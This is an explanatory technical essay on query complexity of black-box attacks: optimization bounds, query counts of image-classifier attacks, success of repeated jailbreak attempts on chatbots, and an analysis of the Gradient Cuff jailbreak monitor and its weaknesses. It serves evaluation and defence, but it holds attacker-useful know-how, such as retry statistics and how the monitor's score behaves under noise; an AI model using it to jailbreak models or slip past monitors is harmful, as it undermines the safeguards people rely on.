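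The proof constructs a function with about 1/ε² stages. In each stage, the center of a well moves in a new, random direction, and the gradient's norm stays above ε until the search has completed every stage. To reach the next stage, a query must land near the new center, which requires a guess whose cosine with the hidden direction exceeds 15/16. A blind guess in many dimensions is exponentially unlikely to be that close, so the search needs an amount of information proportional to d. With noisy answers, collecting it takes order d/ε² queries per stage, or order d/ε⁴ queries over all stages.

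Xia and Yuan also had to rule out shortcuts. One is to query ahead, before learning the later directions. A query chosen without knowing a direction is almost perpendicular to it, and they build the function so that such a query reveals nothing about that direction. Another is to evaluate the same random draw at several points to cancel the noise. If the noise varied linearly with position, three equally spaced queries would cancel it and could still reveal where the well had moved. Xia and Yuan therefore build the noise from the same mathematical components as the well, so any combination of answers that cancels the noise also cancels the information.

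Even without noise, each query gives only about one measurement of a direction with d unknown components. Each stage therefore takes on the order of d queries, and the total is on the order of d/ε².

### Two values with the same randomness

The d/ε⁴ rate requires the two values in each difference to share a random draw. For convex functions, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2014) showed in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that order d/ε² queries are necessary and sufficient to get within ε of the minimum when two values share each draw. The search needs at least order d²/ε² queries if each draw gives only one noisy value.

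When two values share a draw, most of their error cancels in the difference, but independent errors remain and add a second factor of d. By the formulas from the previous section, keeping the bias bound μL√d below ε requires μ to be at most ε/(L√d). The noise then adds at least 2d²σ²L²/ε² to V. Substituting this into 2LΔV/ε⁴ gives a query count of order d²/ε⁶.

Ye and Chang (2025), in *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?*, proved a guarantee of the same order for a method that makes one new query per step and subtracts the previous step's answer. With exact values, the number of queries it needs to reach a stationary point is linear in d, at order d/ε³. The two-point method needs fewer, at order d/ε², so skipping the second query does not improve the guarantee.

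Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization* that the d² factor remains even for smoother functions, which allow longer steps. Their result covers strongly convex functions, which curve upward at no less than a fixed rate in every direction, with fresh independent noise in each value. For any smoothness order β above 2, the search needs on the order of d² × ε^(−β/(β−1)) queries. Raising β from 3 towards infinity improves only the accuracy factor, from ε^(−1.5) towards ε^(−1). The worst-case error hardly falls until the number of queries reaches the order of d², about 17 million for d = 4,096. An AI research system did nearly all of the work on this result.

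The table gives the rates with all other quantities held fixed.

| What the queries return | Function and goal | Order of queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | Smooth; gradient at most ε | d/ε², necessary and sufficient | Nesterov; Xia and Yuan |
| Noisy values, draws reusable | Smooth; gradient at most ε | d/ε⁴, necessary and sufficient | Ghadimi and Lan; Xia and Yuan |
| One new exact value per step | Smooth; gradient at most ε | d/ε³, sufficient | Ye and Chang |
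| One new noisy value per step | Smooth; gradient at most ε | d²/ε⁶, sufficient | Ye and Chang |
| Two noisy values per draw | Convex; within ε of the minimum | d/ε², necessary and sufficient | Duchi and colleagues |
| One noisy value per draw | Convex; within ε of the minimum | d²/ε², necessary | Duchi and colleagues |
| Fresh noise in every value | Strongly convex, smoothness β; within ε of the minimum | d² × ε^(−β/(β−1)), necessary and sufficient | Zhang and colleagues |

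The d² penalty does not apply to every problem. Duchi and colleagues note that for linear functions, one noisy value per draw does nearly as well as two, and Ye and Chang obtain a linear dependence on d for least-squares problems.

An image classifier that returns repeatable scores fits the first row. A chatbot that samples each response separately adds fresh noise to every value, so the d/ε⁴ guarantee does not apply, even if the attacker always queries in pairs.

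Somebody who runs the model can generate two responses from the same random seed so that they share their randomness. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* to compare different models on the same questions, and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. Sharing the seed leaves the average difference between two scores unchanged and lowers the variance of that difference by twice the scores' covariance. *Cord* (2026) derives a similar formula for comparing different settings of one model on one prompt. The gain disappears if the model always picks the most likely token, because there is no randomness to share.

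Ghadimi and Lan assume that F is smooth for each fixed random draw. A chatbot does not meet this assumption even when queries share a seed, because the refusal verdict still jumps between 0 and 1 as the input changes, just as it does at temperature 0.

In the earlier example, a prompt has a refusal loss near one half and a step raises it by 0.01. With independent sampling, the difference between two verdicts has a variance of 0.5. In the best case, a shared seed makes the verdicts differ in only 1% of draws, and the variance falls to about 0.01. The attacker then needs about 100 responses per point instead of 5,000 to reduce the sampling noise to the level of the variance from the choice of directions. A shorter step still makes the slope estimate noisier, but in proportion to 1/μ instead of 1/μ². In practice the reduction is probably smaller, since one different token early in a response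 can change everything after it. An attacker can use this technique only if the service lets callers fix the seed.

### Effective dimension

These bounds include the factor d because they cover functions that curve in every direction. Many functions are nearly flat in most directions, and a search on them can take far fewer queries.

The effective dimension E of a function f is the sum of its curvatures along its main axes, divided by the largest of them. If f curves equally in k directions and is flat in the rest, then E = k. *DPZero* (2023) gives the example of curvatures that fall in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/d. Here f curves in every direction, but E grows only like the logarithm of d, reaching about 9 for d = 4,096 and 13 for d = 270,000.

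Overshooting does harm only in directions where f curves. With exact values, the possible loss from a step is therefore at most (L/2)γ²(E + 2)G², with E in place of d. The estimate is no more accurate, but most of its error lies in directions where moving changes f very little.

Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, turned this into a precise bound. They define T as LΔ/ε² and assume that a single limit on upward curvature, with effective dimension E, holds wherever f is below its starting value. Under this assumption, a two-point search that keeps only the steps that lower f needs at most 12ET + 26T + 3 exact values of f. When ET is at most d, no randomized method can improve on the order ET. For a 300 by 300 color image with T = 100, the upper bound is about 123,000 queries if E = 100 and 324 million if E = d.

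The saving depends on choosing directions at random. A deterministic method needs on the order of d × min(T, √(ET)) queries, up to a logarithmic factor, or about 27 million in the same example, ignoring constants. Someone who knows in advance which directions a method will try can construct a function whose important directions the method misses. Peng and colleagues point out that a search with random seeds fixed beforehand counts as deterministic, and they defeated one such search in an experiment.

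Similar reasoning applies to noisy values. If the values share a draw, the sufficient number of queries falls from order d/ε⁴ to E/ε⁴. If the noise is independent, a small E reduces both the loss from overshooting and the bias, so the number falls from order d²/ε⁶ to E²/ε⁶, provided the limit also covers downward curvature. The saving depends on the method. *DPZero* analyzes a private training algorithm that adds random noise to the estimated gradient, and finds that its error still grows linearly with d even when E is small.

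The best-known evidence for small effective dimensions comes from fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned language models with up to 66 billion parameters using two evaluations per step. On a 13-billion-parameter model, 20,000 steps were enough to beat ordinary fine-tuning or come within 1% of it on 7 of 11 tasks. If the number of evaluations needed grew in proportion to d, 20,000 steps would have been far too few. They attribute this success to a low effective dimension near the path of the search, and they found that the method worked only with prompts that make the task resemble the model's original training.

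*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) describes the evidence for this explanation as indirect and notes that calculating the effective dimension takes a lot of compute. The fine-tuning results also concern a model's weights, whereas an attacker changes the input, where the curvature could be spread over more or fewer directions.

### Crossing a boundary

An attacker needs an input on the other side of a decision boundary, which doesn't have to be a stationary point because the gradient there may be steep. A stationary point may also be useless to them. If a chatbot refuses a prompt almost every time, its refusal loss can be nearly flat around that prompt, so the search may meet the theoretical goal before it has made any progress.

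Crossing a boundary can be much easier, as a linear classifier shows. The shortest perturbation that crosses its boundary follows the gradient. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that a perturbation restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space must be about √(d/m) times as long. If m is 1% of d, that is ten times the shortest length, which may still be too small to notice in an image.

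For an attacker with exact scores, d/r² perpendicular random directions are therefore enough if the allowed perturbation is r times as long as the shortest successful one. With d = 4,096 and r = 10, 41 directions are enough, which takes 42 queries including the one at the starting point. The number of directions is still proportional to d, but allowing a perturbation ten times as long as the shortest divides it by 100.

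Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many label-only queries an attacker needs to cause half as many errors as one who knows the classifier completely. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the type of data and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. Each answer is yes or no, so q queries can distinguish at most 2^q cases. If the decision boundary depends heavily on the training examples, the attacker needs many queries to locate it.

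Głuch and Urbanke prove that attacking a simple network with quadratic units takes at least order d queries on one synthetic task. On another, attacking a nearest-neighbor classifier takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. They suggest that linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks may be much less secure because their decision boundaries vary less.

Prior knowledge can further reduce the number of queries needed. Xia and Yuan's proof assumes that each hidden direction is drawn uniformly at random, so it doesn't cover an attacker who already has a good idea of where to look, as someone with a similar open model may. If all the relevant variation lies in k known directions, the attacker can search only those, and k replaces d in the upper bounds. The lower bounds prove only that some smooth functions are hard to search, so a defender can't treat them as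 a guarantee for a particular model.

The bounds also assume that the attacker chooses each query. When observations are placed at random, the error rate for locating a minimum depends exponentially on the dimension d, according to *Gradient-free stochastic optimization of derivatives under strong convexity* (Akhavan, Louati and Tsybakov, 2026). With queries chosen one after another, the dimension multiplies the error by at most d². An attacker who could only read a log of other people's queries would face a problem more like the random case, which is much harder.

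### Discrete text

All the bounds in the table except Duchi and colleagues' require a function whose slope changes gradually. Kinks alone are manageable, and Xia and Yuan also give bounds for functions that have them. The goal is then to find a point where some weighted average of the gradients within a distance δ has length at most ε. The hardest such functions need on the order of d/(δε³) function values if the values are noisy, and at least on the order of d/(δε) if they are exact.

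Text is a bigger problem, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. The smallest possible edit changes a whole token, which may have no effect or may reverse the meaning of a sentence. The limit L on how fast the gradient changes is therefore undefined for text, so an attacker can't rely on the upper bounds, nor a defender on the lower bounds.

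A monitor that runs the model can avoid this by perturbing the embeddings, the lists of continuously varying numbers that represent tokens inside the model. An attacker who can only submit text cannot perturb the embeddings directly.

An attacker can in principle make the problem smooth by treating the probability of each token at each position as a variable. The average outcome over prompts drawn from these probabilities varies smoothly with them, but each query tests only one prompt, which adds noise. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of variables d is 2 million, and d² is 4 trillion. A practical search over prompts must therefore rely on structure in language and in the model that worst-case theory leaves out.

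## How many queries do attacks use in practice?

Attacks on image classifiers use far fewer queries than the worst-case rates suggest. In 2017, one attack could take hundreds of thousands of queries, but by 2019 the average on the same classifier was below 200. Most of the savings came from assumptions about which perturbations work. Attacks on chatbots mostly search over text without estimating a gradient, so it is more useful to measure how their chance of success grows with the number of attempts.

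### From one pixel at a time to random search

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates slopes one coordinate at a time. The paper attacks Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, whose inputs have 299 by 299 pixels in three colors. Each input has d = 268,203 coordinates, so estimating one full gradient with central differences takes 536,406 queries.

They assumed that a coarse perturbation would be enough, so they searched over a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 coordinates, and stretched it to the size of the image. They also updated the image after measuring 128 slopes, without ever computing a full gradient estimate. Each attack could use up to 384,000 queries. The attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success, and 88.9% of the attacks on 150 images succeeded.

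The coarse pattern sometimes failed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues could make the classifier label one photo of a bagel "grand piano" only by refining the pattern gradually, and the search took about 3.9 million queries.

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues switched to random directions and relied on errors averaging out over many steps. Their attacks took a median of 11,550 queries when aiming at a particular wrong label. They reported that this was two to three orders of magnitude fewer than earlier methods based on gradient estimates.

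In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how poor a gradient estimate can be and still produce a successful attack. They changed every pixel value by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a single step. They used the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and chose the sign at random for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were correct. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images.

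They also proved that random-direction estimates are close to the best possible when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient and has far fewer than d queries. Further savings therefore had to come from prior knowledge, and they found two sources of it:

- Gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good first guess for the next one.
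- Neighboring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so one number can stand for a whole tile. Tiles k pixels wide divide the number of coordinates by k².

With a limit of 10,000 queries, an attack using only random directions succeeded on 77.8% of images and averaged 1,735 queries. Reusing earlier gradients raised the success rate to 88.4%, with an average of 1,781 queries. Adding tiles as well raised the success rate to 95.4% and lowered the average to 1,117 queries.

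These averages cover only successful attacks, so they don't show the queries saved by reusing gradients. Reusing gradients also led to success on harder images, which raised its average. On the images where plain random directions succeeded, reusing gradients averaged 1,214 queries, and both changes together averaged 703.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. It changes a square patch of the image and keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the runner-up shrinks, so each query tests only whether one fairly large change helped. On Inception v3, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of images with an average of 197 queries and a median of 24.

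| Untargeted attack on Inception v3 | Assumption that saves queries | Average queries per success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate at a time (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | Coarse perturbations are enough | Not reported; limit of 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Random directions (tested by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry) | Errors average out over steps | 1,735 | 77.8% |
| Random directions with prior knowledge (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry) | Successive gradients and neighboring pixels are similar | 1,117 | 95.4% |
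| Random search (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Large changes to whole patches work | 197 | 99.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the teams used different images, and because the 2017 attack minimized the length of the perturbation while the others had to keep the change to each pixel value within a fixed limit.

### Why the size of the image hardly matters

More recently, Javeri and colleagues measured attacks on undefended classifiers as a baseline for a defense. They used 1,000 test images from each dataset and stopped each attack after 1,000 queries. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

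The last column of the table includes the queries used in failed attacks. If each failure uses all 1,000 queries and s is the success rate, the total number of queries per success is the reported average plus 1,000 × (1 − s)/s.

| Attack | What the attacker must limit | Classifier | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Queries per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
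| Square Attack | Largest change | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.4% | 112 | 119 |
| Square Attack | Largest change | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 134 | 139 |
| SignHunter, which searches for the gradient's signs | Largest change | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.0% | 230 | 240 |
| Random directions with prior knowledge | Largest change | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 98.0% | 186 | 206 |
| Random directions with prior knowledge | Largest change | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 252 | 401 |
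| Random directions with prior knowledge | Largest change | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 76.5% | 320 | 628 |
| Square Attack | Total length | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 466 | 606 |
| Random directions with prior knowledge | Total length | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.7% | 546 | 755 |
| BruSLe, which changes a few pixels | Number of pixels | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 235 | 488 |

Counting failures makes little difference for Square Attack under a maximum-change limit, but it nearly doubles the cost of the attack on ViT-B/16.

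The dimension d rises from 3,072 on CIFAR-10 to about 150,000 on ImageNet, a factor of 49. Square Attack's average query count rises by only 19%, for at least three reasons.

One is the limit itself. A maximum change of 0.05 lets every pixel value move by 0.05 at the same time, so the whole perturbation can have a length of 0.05√d. That is 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 19.4 for ImageNet. The previous section showed that about d/r² random directions are enough to cross a flat boundary if the allowed perturbation is r times as long as the shortest successful one. If the shortest one has length ρ, then r = 0.05√d/ρ, and

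d/r² = (ρ/0.05)²

The dimension cancels. If ρ were 0.5, about 100 directions would be enough for an image of any size. (This is only a rough guide, because real boundaries curve and a sum of random directions doesn't use the limit evenly.)

The formula also predicts how the number of queries changes when the attacker must limit the total length instead. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a length limit of 5 on ResNet-50, which is 3.9 times shorter than 19.4, so the attack should need about 15 times as many queries. The median rose from 11 to 170, or 15-fold, and the average from 73 to 616, or 8-fold. On Inception v3, the median rose 16-fold compared with a predicted 27-fold, so the close match on ResNet-50 is probably partly luck.

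Structured perturbations also reduce the number of queries. Convolutional networks combine neighboring pixels, so changes with the same sign in one patch add up, while independent changes partly cancel. In tests on ResNet-50, changing randomly scattered pixels with random signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the same number of pixels into a square cut this to 153, and giving the whole square one sign per color cut it to 73.

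The attack also sets the size of the squares as a fraction of the image. If each square covers 5% of the image, about 20 squares fill it, whether the image is 32 or 224 pixels wide. With three color channels, the search involves about 60 up-or-down choices, so its effective dimension is far below d.

The third reason is that an ordinary classifier's decision boundary is very close to its inputs. Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. Its starting pattern of random vertical stripes fooled the classifier on at least half of the images before any search began.

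Queries help much less when the boundary is farther away. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained on adversarial examples. They ran the attack 50 times on each image, with up to 20,000 queries per run and a million in total, and the classifier still labeled 88% of the images correctly. A low query count therefore depends on the classifier and the limit as well as the attack.

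The same attack on the same architecture can give different counts. For ResNet-50, Javeri and colleagues report an average of 134 queries and Andriushchenko and colleagues report 73, both with a maximum change of 0.05. Javeri and colleagues' 1,000-query cutoff can't alone explain their higher average, because cutting off the longest attacks lowers an average over successes. The two teams may have used different trained weights, or the attack may behave differently when it is configured for a smaller query budget.

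### What label-only access adds

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that the median targeted attack took 49,624 queries when each query returned only the top label and its score, about four times as many as when it returned all the scores. When each query returned only the top label, the median rose to 2.7 million.

Most of this increase came from the method. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses labels with fewer queries by estimating the gradient's direction at the decision boundary. At the boundary, even a tiny step can change the label, so the label after a random step shows whether the slope in that direction is positive or negative. Adding up the random directions, each multiplied by its sign, gives an estimate that on average points in the gradient's direction as the step size shrinks.

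Losing the size of each slope reduces accuracy only modestly. With Gaussian directions, a signed direction has an average component of √(2/π), or about 0.80, along the gradient, while its random part is as long as it is with exact slopes. When P is much smaller than d, the cosine with the true gradient is therefore about 0.80 × √(P/d), compared with √(P/d) for exact slopes. Matching the accuracy of exact slopes takes π/2, or about 1.6, times as many directions. The attacker also needs queries to find the boundary and to return to it after every step.

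*RayS* (2020) describes a label-only attack that, like Square Attack, searches without estimating a gradient. It flips the sign of the perturbation in whole blocks of the image and checks whether this brings the decision boundary closer. On ResNet-50, with a maximum change of 0.05, it succeeded on 99.8% of images, using an average of 574 queries and a median of 296. Square Attack averaged 73 queries with a median of 11 on the same architecture and limit, so having only labels raised the average about 8 times and the median about 27 times.

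*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) says that score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-only attacks require thousands. The label-only figure looks too high for untargeted attacks under a maximum-change limit, since several hundred queries were enough in 2020.

The same tests again show how averages over successful attacks can mislead. HopSkipJumpAttack had a lower median than RayS, at 183 queries, but it succeeded on only the easiest 19.9% of the images.

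In 2019, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright noted that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours, and 574 take about 19 seconds. But some queries may be riskier for the attacker than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that existing label-only attacks count all queries equally, even though they make many queries that return labels that can cause problems for the attacker.

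### Chatbots and repeated attempts

Because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, most published attacks on chatbots search over whole prompts. Some generate many candidate prompts, often with another language model, and keep those that work best. Others compute exact gradients on an open model and then try the resulting text on a closed one. Neither approach needs to estimate gradients from queries. Gradient estimation remains useful when a model accepts images, as in the attack by Sun and colleagues on a model that reads text from images.

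Attackers also have a statistical reason not to estimate the slope of a refusal loss. Suppose a prompt gets a non-refusal 1% of the time, and a change in wording would double this to 2%. The attacker needs about 295 responses to each version before the difference between the two measured rates is as large as its standard error. By then they would already have about nine non-refusals. If one is enough, measuring the slope takes more queries than resending the original prompt until it works. An attacker who wants a prompt that works nearly every time has more reason to compare wordings carefully.

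For a single request, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5%, this is 40% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. But an evaluation covers many requests with different success rates. The table shows three hypothetical sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 5% on the first attempt. In the middle column, the rates follow a beta distribution (a standard model for varying probabilities) with parameters 0.25 and 4.75.

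| Attempts per request | Every request has a 5% success rate | Rates vary widely | One request in ten succeeds half the time, the others never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 74% | 10% |

The success rate for one attempt poorly predicts the success of an attacker who can make a hundred, so evaluators need to report the rate at several numbers of attempts. If rates vary widely, as in the middle column, the share of requests still unsuccessful after k attempts falls slowly, roughly as k^(−1/4). Making ten times as many attempts then leaves more than half of those requests unsuccessful.

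In Larsen's 2025 measurements, most harmful prompts got the same verdict in all 20 runs, while the rest got mixed verdicts. This suggests that rates vary widely, at least for small open models.

A prompt that is refused 20 times in a row may still be unsafe. A prompt with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance of being refused 20 times in a row, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. After 20 straight refusals, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 14%.

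Real attackers can also do better than any column in the table shows, because they can learn from failures and change their approach. The formula assumes that attempt 100 is no more likely to succeed than the first.

Errors by the judge make attacks look more successful than they are. If a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for compliance, 63% of requests will show at least one apparent success after 100 attempts, even if the model refused every time. Evaluations with many attempts therefore need a much more accurate judge, or a person to check the apparent successes.

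## What does a monitor measure when it estimates a gradient norm?

Gradient Cuff, the detector introduced in the first section, looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. It samples the model's responses to a prompt and to slightly shifted copies of it, and rejects the prompt if the shifts change the refusal rate too much. Hu and colleagues call this sensitivity a gradient norm. Judging by their own numbers, it seems closer to a simpler quantity, the typical change in refusal rate after a random shift of fixed length, and this difference matters for false alarms.

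### The two steps

In the first step, the monitor samples N responses to the prompt and searches each one for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The share of responses without such a phrase, f(x), estimates the refusal loss. If f(x) is below 0.5, the monitor rejects the prompt.

With N = 10, this step rejects a prompt if the model refuses it at least six times. It rejects about 85% of prompts that the model refuses 70% of the time, but only about 5% of those that the model refuses 30% of the time. Most jailbreaks that work reliably therefore pass this step, and the second step is meant to catch them.

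In the second step, the monitor perturbs the prompt's embeddings. It draws a random Gaussian direction, multiplies it by μ = 0.02 and adds the result to every token's embedding. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, the two open models in the main tests, each token's embedding has d = 4,096 numbers. Because every token gets the same shift, the perturbation has 4,096 dimensions however long the prompt is. With a separate shift for each token, it would have 204,800 dimensions for a 50-token prompt.

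The monitor then samples N responses to the shifted prompt and calculates the new share of non-refusals. It repeats this for P directions, combines the differences into a one-sided gradient estimate g, and rejects the prompt if the norm of g exceeds a threshold.

The full check samples N responses at the original prompt and N at each of the P shifted prompts, so it uses N(P + 1) queries, or 110 when N = P = 10. A prompt that fails the first step uses only 10 queries. If a prompt passes both steps, the model generates one more response for the user.

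Hu and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. They ran the check on these prompts and chose the value at which the two steps together would reject at most a target share of them, usually 5%.

### Why a length is easier than a direction

As the first section explained, slopes along Gaussian directions have a standard deviation of G, the length of the true gradient, if the values are exact and the step is short. The squared slope therefore averages G². Its variance is 3G⁴ − G⁴ = 2G⁴, because the fourth power of the slope averages 3G⁴. The average of P squared slopes then has a relative error of

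√(2/P)

With P = 10 directions, the relative error is 45% for G² and about 22% for G, whatever the dimension. The estimated norm is between 0.63 and 1.35 times the true norm 90% of the time. Estimating the norm to within about 10% takes 50 directions, while estimating a vector whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.9 takes about 17,500.

Gradient Cuff does not average the squared slopes. It builds the whole vector g and takes its length, but the result is almost the same. Ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and each is about √d = 64 long, so the squared lengths of their contributions simply add up. The length of g is therefore about

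√(d/P) × (root-mean-square slope)

For d = 4,096 and P = 10, the estimate g is about 20.2 times as long as the gradient. Only about 0.2% of g's squared length comes from its component along the gradient.

The extra factor is harmless as long as the threshold includes it too. But a threshold is valid for only one value of P, because going from 10 to 40 directions halves every score.

### What the theorem guarantees

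Hu and colleagues prove a theorem about the error of g as a vector. The main statement says how the error changes with N and P but not how large it is. The proof in the appendix gives an explicit bound. With a probability of at least (1 − δ)(1 − p(1 − p)/(Nε²)), the error is at most

√d Lμ + r + √d ε/μ

Here p is the refusal rate, L limits how fast the gradient changes, ε is the error allowed in a function value, and δ is any number between 0 and 1. The quantity r must satisfy

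r² ≥ (3d/(δP)) × (3G² + L²μ²(d + 2)(d + 4)/4 + 4ε²/μ²)

With d = 4,096 and P = 10, the 3G² term alone makes r at least 61G. Even that value requires δ = 1, for which the guaranteed probability is zero. An estimator that always returned zero would have an error of G. Under this bound, reducing r to G with δ = 0.1 requires at least 369,000 directions, or 3.7 million responses at N = 10.

Noise weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the model refuses 10% of the time at the original prompt and after every shift, so the true gradient is zero and the error is the length of the estimate. With N = 10 and the most favorable choice of δ and ε, the bound guarantees with 25% probability that the error is below about 1,090. But the estimate can hardly be longer than about 1,012 with these settings, so the guarantee is uninformative. The 25% probability also accounts for noise at only one of the 11 points.

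Sampling more directions can't fix this on its own, because the first and last terms of the error bound do not depend on P, the number of directions. The detector may still work well, since it needs only the gradient's norm, whereas the theorem bounds the error in the whole vector.

### The score as a change in refusal rate

The following calculation is not in Hu and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their settings. Each slope is a change in f divided by μ, so the score is about

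(√(d/P)/μ) × (root-mean-square change in refusal rate)

The factor in front is 20.24/0.02, or 1,012. A refusal rate can't change by more than 1, so the highest possible score should be about 1,012.

Hu and colleagues report scores for prompts made with GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of text to a harmful request. On LLaMA-2, the median and the 75th percentile were both 1,013.24, within about 0.1% of the calculated ceiling. The formula printed in the paper adds up the P contributions without dividing by P, which would put the ceiling near 10,100, so the program must have divided by P.

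Drawing new random directions for each prompt would change the ceiling by about 1% from one prompt to the next. Exactly the same value appears several times, so the program probably reused the same ten directions.

LLaMA-2's threshold of 429 corresponds to a typical change in refusal rate of 0.42, and Vicuna's threshold of 131 corresponds to a change of 0.13. At a 5% target for false positives, the monitor therefore rejects a prompt on Vicuna after a change less than a third as large as the change required on LLaMA-2.

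### Is the score a gradient?

A prompt that passes the first step reaches the ceiling only if the model answers it all ten times and then refuses in all 100 responses to the shifted copies. Refusals then become more common in every direction, whereas on a slope they would become more common in about half of the directions and less common in the other half. A narrow peak of the refusal loss would produce this pattern, and the gradient at the top of a smooth peak is zero.

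Blurring the function doesn't change this. The gradient of the blurred function is the average of (change in f) × u/μ over all directions u. If f changes by −1 in nearly every direction, this average is close to zero because u averages to zero.

Using more directions would distinguish a slope from a peak. As the number of directions P grows, the length of g approaches G on a slope, but at a peak it shrinks in proportion to 1/√P, from 1,012 with 10 directions to 101 with 1,000 and 10 with 100,000. So the prompts with the highest scores, including at least half of the GCG prompts on LLaMA-2, may have gradients close to zero.

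The score can still be useful. If a jailbreak depends on its exact wording, a small shift may make the model refuse, and the score measures that fragility. But "gradient norm" is a misleading name for the score, and theory about the accuracy of gradient estimates is little help in predicting how well the detector should work.

The score could work where a gradient estimate would fail. At temperature 0 on a fully repeatable server, f is always 0 or 1 and its slope is zero almost everywhere, but the score would still measure how many of the shifts change the verdict. If two of ten shifts turned an answer into a refusal, the score would be 1,012 × √0.2 = 453, which is above LLaMA-2's threshold. The check would take 11 responses instead of 110, because repeat samples would add nothing. Hu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so their results don't show how well this 11-response version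 would detect jailbreaks.

### Noise and false alarms

Even if the shifts have no effect on the refusal rate, the measured shares differ by chance. For a refusal rate p, each share has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, and the difference between two shares has twice that. The score from noise alone is therefore about

1,012 × √(2p(1 − p)/N)

| Refusal rate, same at every point | Score from noise alone, N = 10 | Score from noise alone, N = 40 |
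|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 45 | 23 |
| 5% | 99 | 49 |
| 10% | 136 | 68 |
| 30% | 207 | 104 |
| 50% | 226 | 113 |

LLaMA-2's threshold of 429 is far above all of these values, so noise alone should rarely trigger it. Noise exceeds Vicuna's threshold of 131 much more often. At a refusal rate of 10% and N = 10, the number of refusals at each point follows a binomial distribution, and the estimated norm for a prompt that is completely insensitive to the shifts exceeds 131 about 40% of the time. The default threshold in Hu and colleagues' released code is 100, about what noise alone produces at a refusal rate of 5%.

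Most harmless prompts avoid this problem because the model never refuses them, so their noise is zero. The false alarms should occur on harmless prompts that the model occasionally refuses. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts pseudo-malicious because they resemble harmful ones only on the surface. One of its examples is a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. If Vicuna refused such a question 10% of the time, adding Gradient Cuff would reduce a user's chance of getting an answer from 90% to a little more than 50%, even if the shifts had no effect.

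Noise can also help detection. A jailbreak that the model refuses 30% of the time has a noise score of about 207, so the second step will usually reject it on Vicuna whether or not it is fragile. The second step therefore acts partly as a stricter limit on the refusal rate. A monitor could apply this limit directly by sampling all 110 responses from the original prompt, which would measure a 10% refusal rate with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Hu and colleagues compared the full method with the first step alone, but they kept the first step at 10 responses and a cutoff of one half, so their comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the shifts.

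The noise is easy to correct for on average. For a share f based on N responses, f(1 − f)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of its variance. The monitor can calculate this estimate for the original prompt, add the average of the estimates for the shifted prompts, and subtract the total from the mean squared change. For an insensitive prompt, the corrected value averages zero at any refusal rate. The corrected value still varies from one check to the next, so the threshold needs some margin.

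### How well it detects jailbreaks

Hu and colleagues disguised 100 harmful requests with six kinds of attack. These were GCG, three methods that rewrite the request (AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP), Base64 encoding, and translation into other languages. They measured false positives on 100 harmless prompts from Chatbot Arena and ran each test with five random seeds.

| Model | Version of the monitor | True positive rate | False positive rate |
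|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Both steps, 1% target | 79.7% | 1.2% |
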